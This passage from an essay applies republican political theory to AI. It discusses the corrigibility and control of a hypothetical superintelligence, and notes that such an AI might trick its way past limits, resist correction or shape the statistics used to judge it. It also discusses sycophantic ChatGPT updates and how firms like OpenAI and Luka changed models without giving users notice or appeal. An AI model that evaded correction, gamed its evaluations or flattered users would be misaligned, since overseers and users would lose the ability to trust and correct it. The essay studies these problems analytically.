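| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
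| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Subsidiarity fails because the AI would do its job so well. Legislatures that saw it succeed in one area would hand it another, and each decision might be democratic and sensible even though together they could leave the legislatures with little to do. Resilience fails because so much would depend on a single system. Rost thinks that firm legal limits and independent reviewers might limit the spread of the AI's powers, and that using several AIs might reduce the danger of relying on one.

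Rost is less hopeful about legitimacy and non-domination. On legitimacy, he separates reasoning that people can't yet inspect, which engineers may be able to fix, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. On non-domination, he compares the AI with a central bank, which legislators can control because they understand enough to change its mandate. Reformers can restructure the oversight of a human institution that dominates people, or replace its officials, but there is no official to replace when the domination comes from the difference in ability between the AI and humans. Rost thinks republicans would then have to rethink what contesting a decision could mean.

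He also argues that safeguards that normally back each other up would fail together with a superintelligence. A central bank can be obscure about its reasoning and still have to testify to legislators, who can replace its governors. But if overseers can't judge what a superintelligence has done, they can neither demand an explanation nor impose a penalty.

Rost treats it as an open technical question whether engineers could find a way for people to shut the AI down, but he says no institution could stop it dominating them. These findings are compatible because an off-switch supplies only one of the things Anna needed to contest a decision, the power to reverse it. She also needed to know that someone had made a decision, and why. People who couldn't tell the AI's good decisions from its bad ones would have little idea when to press the switch.

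Rost may exaggerate how helpless people would be. Anna can't audit an account, but she knows that she hasn't seen her friend since March. Similarly, people could often object to what an AI did to them without following its reasoning, though they would miss slow or well-hidden harms. Rost also quickly infers uncontrolled power from superior ability, but how much a superintelligence could do would depend partly on what people had connected it to. Those who fear superintelligence expect it to talk or trick its way past such limits. They may be right, but that prediction doesn't follow from its intelligence alone.

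### An AI that people can correct

Engineers call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or shut it down, even when it has some incentive to resist. Rost describes several ways a superintelligence might be corrigible. It might value being corrected, or it might work out that accepting correction keeps people's trust. It might be built so that it cannot bypass its controls. It might also not be clever enough to bypass them, though it would then hardly be the superintelligence Rost set out to discuss.

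Of these, only controls that the AI can't get round would count as a check in Pettit's sense. An AI that accepts correction because it sees the point of doing so is like Anna's father when he promises to let her uncle decide. Rost's historical example is Cincinnatus. The Romans made him dictator in 458 BC, and he won his war and resigned within sixteen days. He may have been modest, but Roman dictators also had a six-month limit and, unlike a superintelligence, lived among people who expected them to step down and could make trouble if they didn't.

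*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making correctability an AI's only goal. In one example, an agent believes it could cut its use of resources to 80 percent with little loss of performance, or to 45 percent if it became "sluggish and stupid", and it leaves the choice to the person it answers to. If designers could fix this goal so firmly that the AI could have no other, it would do more for freedom than fixed kindness would, because a human being would decide what is good for people, a decision that a kind AI has to make itself.

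*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), another proposal of this sort, acknowledges that people could redirect a correctable AI from broadly beneficial goals to "limited private interests", so somebody must decide which people may change it and in what ways. If only a company or a general may do so, everyone else has a human master with a superhuman servant instead of a superhuman master. Correction gives the people who depend on the AI control over it only if they share in correcting it.

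### AIs that check one another

Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AIs that keep one another in check. Hinton has a similar hope, since he thinks only caring AIs will be able to protect people from rogue ones.

Giving AIs the power to block one another could make people much safer. Suppose any one of three AIs can block the other two, and each has a 10 percent chance of turning against people. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three turn is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But if all three have the same hidden flaw from the same training, the chance is still 10 percent. So the benefit depends heavily on how different the AIs are.

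Dividing power among several AIs does not by itself make people freer. They would be like Simpson's slave with three masters, who is safe only while two of them refuse to help the third. In Lovett and Pettit's example, would-be attackers in a park have trouble finding one another and agreeing on a plan, but three AIs in constant contact might coordinate in a second. Even if the AIs never joined forces, people would still have no say in what the AIs allowed one another to do to them.

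Some versions would give people a say. People might be able to take a complaint about one AI to another that could overrule it, or leave one AI's service for another's. An AI might also advise the people who held the off-switch by explaining what the more powerful system was doing, much as somebody might go through Anna's bank statement with her. That would help with the problem Rost thinks institutions can't solve, provided that people could choose their advisers and compare what different ones told them. In each of these versions, people have control because they can do something for themselves. If they couldn't, having several AIs would only mean having several protectors. Dividing power among Ruth, a representative and a tribunal was the best anyone could offer Tom because he couldn't hold any of it himself, but most people could hold some.

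### Deferring to a better judge

Some people would be happy to leave decisions to an AI that decided better than they would. Airline passengers let the pilot fly the plane, and nobody thinks this makes them slaves. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Rost discusses, held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps you do what you already have reason to do. You must be able to judge the authority's record, even if you don't understand its reasoning.

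Rost answers this with David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better than someone entitles you to give them orders. American courts have already had to separate expertise from authority. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but required warnings about its limitations. As Rost reads the case, the program could inform a sentence but not determine it. This worked because judges could still assess each offender themselves.

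*On Controllability of AI* (2020) says that where a friendly system knows better than people what will keep them happy and safe, the AI is in control. The people may have agreed to this at the start, but to remain free they must also be able to end the arrangement. Andrea remains free after handing over the keys to her drinks cupboard because she can have them back at a day's notice. Airline passengers depend on the pilot only until the plane lands, and the pilot answers to an aviation authority throughout. Rost finds the same requirement in theories that treat rulers as trustees. The beneficiaries need not have chosen their trustee, but they must be able to end the trust.

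Deference leaves people in control when they can take it back. With a superintelligence, they could do that only if they could correct it or shut it down, and they would also have to notice that something had gone wrong. Rost warns that an AI able to predict people very well could shape the measures they used to judge it. If it ran the hospitals and also compiled the health statistics, its record might look excellent whether or not the hospitals were run well. If people could not take their deference back, they would have chosen a master for their children as well as for themselves.

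## AI firms that protect their users, 2023 to 2026

People can already depend on an AI that somebody else controls, even without superintelligence. Many turn to chatbots for advice and company, and the *provider*, the firm that runs a chatbot, can change or withdraw it without asking them. Providers have sometimes done this to protect users. Pettit thinks collective bodies can dominate people, so on his view a considerate firm raises the same question as Anna's considerate father. For each change, one can ask whether users were given notice and reasons, could appeal, and had an acceptable alternative.

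### Replika's companions

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, which some treat as a friend and others as a partner. In February 2023 Luka, the company that runs it, removed sexually explicit roleplay. Lange (2026) reports in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that users went back to companions they had talked to for months or years and found them "cold" and "distant". Many called the change a betrayal.

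Luka had grounds for caution, because Italy's data protection authority ordered it that month to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. But the update also changed adults' companions without warning. In March, after weeks of protest, Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before February. Like Anna if her father relented about her friend, these users got what they wanted only because Luka changed its mind, since they could not appeal to anyone with the power to make it reconsider. They could delete the app, but they couldn't take their companions with them because the companions ran on Luka's systems.

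### GPT-4o goes and comes back

Many people liked the warmth of GPT-4o, one of the models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, but that warmth could be excessive. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 because of "overly agreeable responses", according to its *Model Release Notes*, and Lange writes that the updated model had validated harmful ideas. OpenAI consulted nobody before withdrawing the update, though few people would have wanted it to wait for a vote.

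In August OpenAI launched GPT-5, a system that chose a suitable model for each request, and simultaneously removed GPT-4o. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users and promised notice if it withdrew the model again.

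The complaints worked, as Hirschman would have expected, because paying customers could cancel their subscriptions. Free users may have been just as fond of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had less to lose by ignoring them and did not restore it for them.

### The safety router

OpenAI's next change was more clearly protective. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI had found in tests that such models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Software called a router would switch models when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen.

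OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in late October, estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users might need such protection. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5. The router had been sending people to the updated model since 3 October.

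| Concern | Weekly users showing possible signs | Fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% |

These are good reasons to switch models when someone is in danger, but weaker evidence that switching prevents harm, because the clinicians rated answers and did not track what happened to users. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers.

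OpenAI admitted that a detector for rare events has to tolerate some false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of suicidal users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If 1,500 users in a million are suicidal, it flags 1,350 of them and 9,985 of the other 998,500, so only about 12 percent of the people it flags are suicidal.

Users began to notice the switches in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the router on "sensitive and emotional topics". Each switch lasted for one message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". The Decoder noted that these topics were much broader than the acute distress mentioned in early September. It also described one user's tests, in which harmless personal remarks and questions about the model's own persona triggered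 the router. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the router off.

OpenAI used its power here. Someone who chose GPT-4o and got another model's answer had an option replaced, which is interference on Pettit's definition. If she didn't notice, she was also mistaken about which model she was using. Telling her when she asked was poor notice, because she would only ask if she already suspected a switch.

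She also had nowhere to appeal. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a subscriber reported that customer support had explained the router. The subscriber asked whether users would ever be able to opt out. The forum automatically closed the thread after 24 hours. In November OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about a new model, GPT-5.1, and received more than 1,200 comments within hours. According to The Decoder, most were critical and staff answered only a few. People complained that grumbling about work or playing out a fight in Dungeons & Dragons could trigger the router. Some were neurodivergent people who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and found the interruptions hard to manage. These were unusually keen users, and most people who use ChatGPT never choose a model.

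By then, some switched answers carried a label naming the model that produced them, which was an improvement. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, partly to let the company "treat adults like adults". In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on worrying things a user has said that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries improved safe responses across conversations by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm.

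None of these measures lets an adult turn the router off. The summaries also add to the problem of notice, because the announcement describes no way for users to read or correct them. OpenAI's reviewers scored them 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. If Anna's father kept a private notebook about her moods and consulted it before deciding what to allow, she would want to see it, even if he wrote it carefully.

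### GPT-4o's retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered more warmth and more ways to adjust their tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The share must have been higher among people who could choose it, since the restoration in August had covered only paying customers.

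OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that GPT-4o would remain available through the API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. A determined user could therefore recreate something like the old ChatGPT, but most people don't know how to, and OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from the API too.

| Change | Notice | Reasons given | Appeal | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
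| Replika, February 2023 | None | Only afterwards | None, though Luka partly relented | Users could leave, but without the companion |
| GPT-4o removed, August 2025 | None before the launch | A simpler system | None, though OpenAI relented for paying users | Rival chatbots, or the API |
| Router, from September 2025 | A general announcement, then an answer if users asked | Protecting people in distress | None | Rival chatbots |
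| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | 15 days | Low use and better replacements | None | Rival chatbots, or the API |

Notice of changes improved over the three years and has improved since. In May 2026 OpenAI gave users 30 days' warning before retiring one model and 90 days' before another. But it set these periods itself and can shorten them, and smaller changes may come with no warning. In January 2026 it shortened one model's reasoning time, and by mistake also shortened the longer setting that users could select. It corrected the mistake on 4 February, almost four weeks later. A user who noticed worse answers in the meantime might well have blamed her own questions.

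### Lange on rewriting a relationship from outside

Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, thinks that the debate about AI companions has overlooked the provider. Other philosophers ask whether an AI could really be a friend, while Lange asks who decides how the friend behaves. He argues that the trust people place in friends presupposes three conditions:

1. What each friend contributes comes from that friend.
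2. No outsider can rewrite how either friend behaves.
3. No outsider can replace one of them while the friendship supposedly continues.

AI companions fail all three. For example, when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it automatically continued people's existing conversations with a newer model.

Lange calls the provider's power *unilateral relationship revision power*. The provider can rewrite how the AI treats a user, but it is outside the relationship, so the user can't hold it to account. He compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Lange argues that even if Roxane knew, she would gain nothing by holding Christian to the words, because they weren't his, and her relationship was not with Cyrano. Similarly, a Replika user who reproached her companion after the update was talking to something that had not made the decision.

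One might object that outsiders shape many human relationships. Parents decide what a nanny does with their child and can dismiss her. Lange replies that parents can ask a nanny to be stricter about bedtimes but can't rewrite her temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire somebody else, and the child will know it's a different person.

Lange doesn't think this power is wrong in itself, since a novelist has it over her characters. He objects to designing a product that encourages the trust and reliance of a personal relationship while keeping the power to rewrite it. He imagines a financial firm that trains its advisers to win clients' deep personal trust but can reassign them at any time. Even if the firm gives notice and pays compensation, he thinks it has encouraged expectations that its own arrangements can't meet. He calls this wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against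 the design but other considerations could outweigh it.

Lange's objection resembles the republican one in that it applies even to a firm that never issues a harmful update. He accepts that the provider's control meets Pettit's 1997 conditions for arbitrary power, but says his argument doesn't rest on domination. A provider that had the same power but never encouraged attachment would dominate its users without committing the wrong he describes.

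Lange explains why a user might feel betrayed by an update, while the republicans explain why she could do so little about it, so the two complaints can call for different remedies. Luka could largely meet Lange's complaint, without giving up any power, by making companions that never hinted at lasting affection. Republicans would be more satisfied if users elected a board that had to approve each update, but the companion still couldn't answer for what it had become.

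Lange recommends three kinds of safeguard. Providers should not design an AI to make promises they won't stand behind, such as "I'll always be here for you". They should keep commercial interests apart from decisions about a companion's behaviour, with independent review of updates, compulsory notice and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. They should provide continuity by giving users a portable record of their conversations, help when a service closes, and a period to opt out of changes to a companion's personality. He says these measures can reduce the problem but not remove it.

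ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, but Lange thinks a weaker form of his complaint applies when a provider can foresee that people will use such a product for companionship and lets them. OpenAI can foresee this, since it measures emotional reliance. In October 2025 it told its models to avoid language that might encourage such reliance, in the spirit of Lange's first safeguard. Yet a user who was already attached might experience this as the sudden coldness that his third safeguard is meant to prevent, so a firm that has encouraged too much attachment can't correct its mistake without letting some people down.

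### To whom the firms answer

Some philosophers doubt that software can dominate anybody, because it has no will. *Digital Domination* discusses a version of this view from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that rule by algorithm could even reduce domination. But they say that a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans must be open to challenge, or the algorithm may carry out its makers' wishes. The same goes for the router. OpenAI decides what triggers it, so OpenAI could dominate users even though the router itself does not.

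*Digital Domination* mostly concerns advertising and social media. One of its examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't give away the surprise. He has changed his behaviour because of what the algorithms could do, even though nobody has interfered with him. A ChatGPT user who leaves out every mention of her feelings to avoid the router does much the same.

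The paper argues that people need ways to hold both algorithms and their developers to account. Jonne Maas, whose doctoral thesis is about designing for non-domination, made the related argument in *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022) that people who rely on an AI system depend on its developers, who seldom have to answer to them. Maas proposed outside audits and systems that let the people affected contest the results. In ChatGPT, that might mean a button for disputing a switch. The button would be useful only if someone who could change the router's settings had to deal with the complaints.

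AI firms do answer to some people. OpenAI had planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT but shelved the idea in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Its expert council on well-being can only advise. When OpenAI announced the council's role, it said it "remains accountable for the choices we make" but did not say to whom.

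Anthropic, the rival firm that makes the chatbot Claude, has arranged to be less answerable to investors. In October 2026, Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's shares. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company the seven founders own carries 50.1 percent of the vote. This may protect users from shareholders who want to profit from their attachment. But like Anna under the inspector she had never met, users can't call on the trustees or replace them.

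Courts offer users more recourse, at least when something has gone badly wrong. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they had encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Four came from individuals who say OpenAI's products harmed them or a family member, and one was a proposed class action over children's data.

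If the states are right, OpenAI protected its users too little. A user who got a stiff answer to a harmless remark has hardly any loss to sue over. A firm that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to set its detector to flag more people, and much less reason to avoid flagging people by mistake. The courts may make ChatGPT safer without giving users any more say in how OpenAI protects them.

*Digital Domination* warns that states can't easily hold multinational firms to account, partly because the firms innovate so quickly. In June 2026, however, the US government acted within a day. The Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. This checked Anthropic's power, but its users lost the models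 until 1 July and had no more say than if Anthropic had withdrawn them itself. On the control reading of domination, a check makes dependents freer only if they have some control over it. American users have a small share of that control because they can vote for the government that controls the Commerce Department, while users elsewhere have none.

### A duty of loyalty

Defenders of care might prefer to make the firms better protectors, perhaps by treating them as *fiduciaries*. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a lawyer, has a legal duty to act loyally towards someone who has trusted them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the American legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies that collect people's data should have similar but more limited duties. Lange thinks fiduciary duties apply with extra force to the makers of AI companions, because these firms create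 the attachment that makes their users vulnerable. A doctor's patients, by contrast, are usually ill before they meet her.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and the legal scholar David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a firm that earns its money by holding people's attention can't be loyal to them without giving up its business. They also feared that talk of loyalty would distract lawmakers from reducing the firms' power. Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law while they pursue profits, so the law could require them to put users first. That seems legally right, but a court would still have to detect disloyalty in a complicated product. Subscriptions reduce the conflict but don't end it, because a firm that sells them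 doesn't want its users to leave.

A duty of loyalty would protect users better than goodwill does, because they could sue. It would also cover the many small design decisions that an appeals body could not review individually. But it would not settle the dispute about the router, because OpenAI could sincerely believe that a stricter model was better for a distressed user. A loyal fiduciary may be as sure of this as Anna's father is about her friend. A duty of loyalty works best against firms that exploit attachment, so users also need a way to appeal decisions made by firms that are kind but mistaken.

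### What European law gives users

European law already provides parts of these remedies. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that ChatGPT was the first chatbot to be classified this way and that OpenAI had four months to comply. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish reports for ChatGPT's search function.

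These duties help regulators more than individual users. Articles 20 and 21 of the Act, which let users complain to the company and then to an outside dispute body, apply to online platforms such as Reddit. Article 17, which requires companies to explain individual restrictions, applies to services that store content for users. A service doesn't take on these obligations by being a search engine, though regulators might decide that other parts of ChatGPT count as a hosting service or a platform. Even then, the rules mainly concern actions such as removing posts and suspending accounts, and would be a poor fit for replacing one model with another.

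Other EU laws offer a little more:

- **Explanation and challenge.** Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects. One rerouted message would probably not qualify. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring and credit, which ordinary conversation with a chatbot doesn't involve.
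- **Data transfer.** Article 20 of the GDPR lets people take away personal data they have provided, in a format that other software can read. This should cover what a user typed, but it doesn't oblige a firm to hand over the model that answered her.
- **Changes to a service.** Article 19 of the EU's 2019 directive on digital content comes closest to what Replika's users lacked. A trader that changes a continuing digital service needs a valid reason stated in the contract, and must tell the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for her, she must usually have reasonable advance notice and may end the contract free of charge.

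The last of these provides notice, reasons and exit, but no appeal that could bring the old service back. As in Beth's case, the exit is less useful than it looks because a portable record doesn't improve the rivals. None of them offers GPT-4o.

Leaving can also be painful. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers, about relationships with AI companions. Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt or grief, and changes to the platform caused distress. The researchers searched for words suggesting attachment and trouble, so the posts can't show how common such feelings are, but they support the recommendation that firms offer emotional as well as technical help to people who want to leave. Firms have little commercial reason to offer this help, which is an argument for requiring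 it.

### When a user cannot contest

So far users have seemed to need more control over their protectors, but the router's purpose makes it hard to give them full control. Someone in a manic episode who believes that ChatGPT has confirmed his special mission won't appeal against an answer that encourages him, and he will turn the router off if he can. Someone planning suicide may also turn it off. In the invented example above, the detector caught 1,350 of 1,500 people in danger. If half of the 1,500 had turned it off, it would have caught only 675, and it might have missed the people who needed it most.

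Some errors also do much more harm than others. In that example, the detector wrongly flags about seven people for every one it flags correctly. If those seven each get one unusually cautious answer and the eighth gets help that keeps him alive, most people would accept the trade. An appeal before the switch would come too late, as it would have for the dying woman who wanted someone to hold her hand. Lange notes that a user who runs a companion on her own computer, and controls how it behaves, is free from the provider's power to rewrite it. She is also out of reach of anyone who might notice she was in trouble.

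This is a strong case for letting a firm act first in an emergency, but a weaker one for OpenAI's routing in September 2025, which also covered emotional topics in general. OpenAI could have let adults opt out of that wider routing while still routing conversations that showed signs of acute danger. Adults could opt out in advance, with a delay before the choice took effect, like the day's notice that Andrea gives for the keys to her drinks cupboard. A day might be too short for someone in a manic episode, so the firm would need medical advice on how long the delay should be.

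Most people in a crisis can complain later, even if they can't at the time. Once calm, a user could ask why ChatGPT had switched models and have a wrong entry removed from her safety summary. An outside panel of clinicians and former patients could check a sample of switches, with users' consent, and order OpenAI to narrow the trigger if it caught too many people who were only complaining about work. The panel would do for users in crisis some of what a representative does for Tom. Neither measure would delay help to anyone in danger.

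The emergency argument hardly applies to GPT-4o's retirement, because OpenAI planned and announced it in advance. GPT-4o had reportedly contributed to suicides, and protecting users might have been a good reason to withdraw it quickly, but OpenAI's announcement cited better replacements and low use. If safety was also a reason, the people who lost GPT-4o had no chance to see or dispute the evidence.
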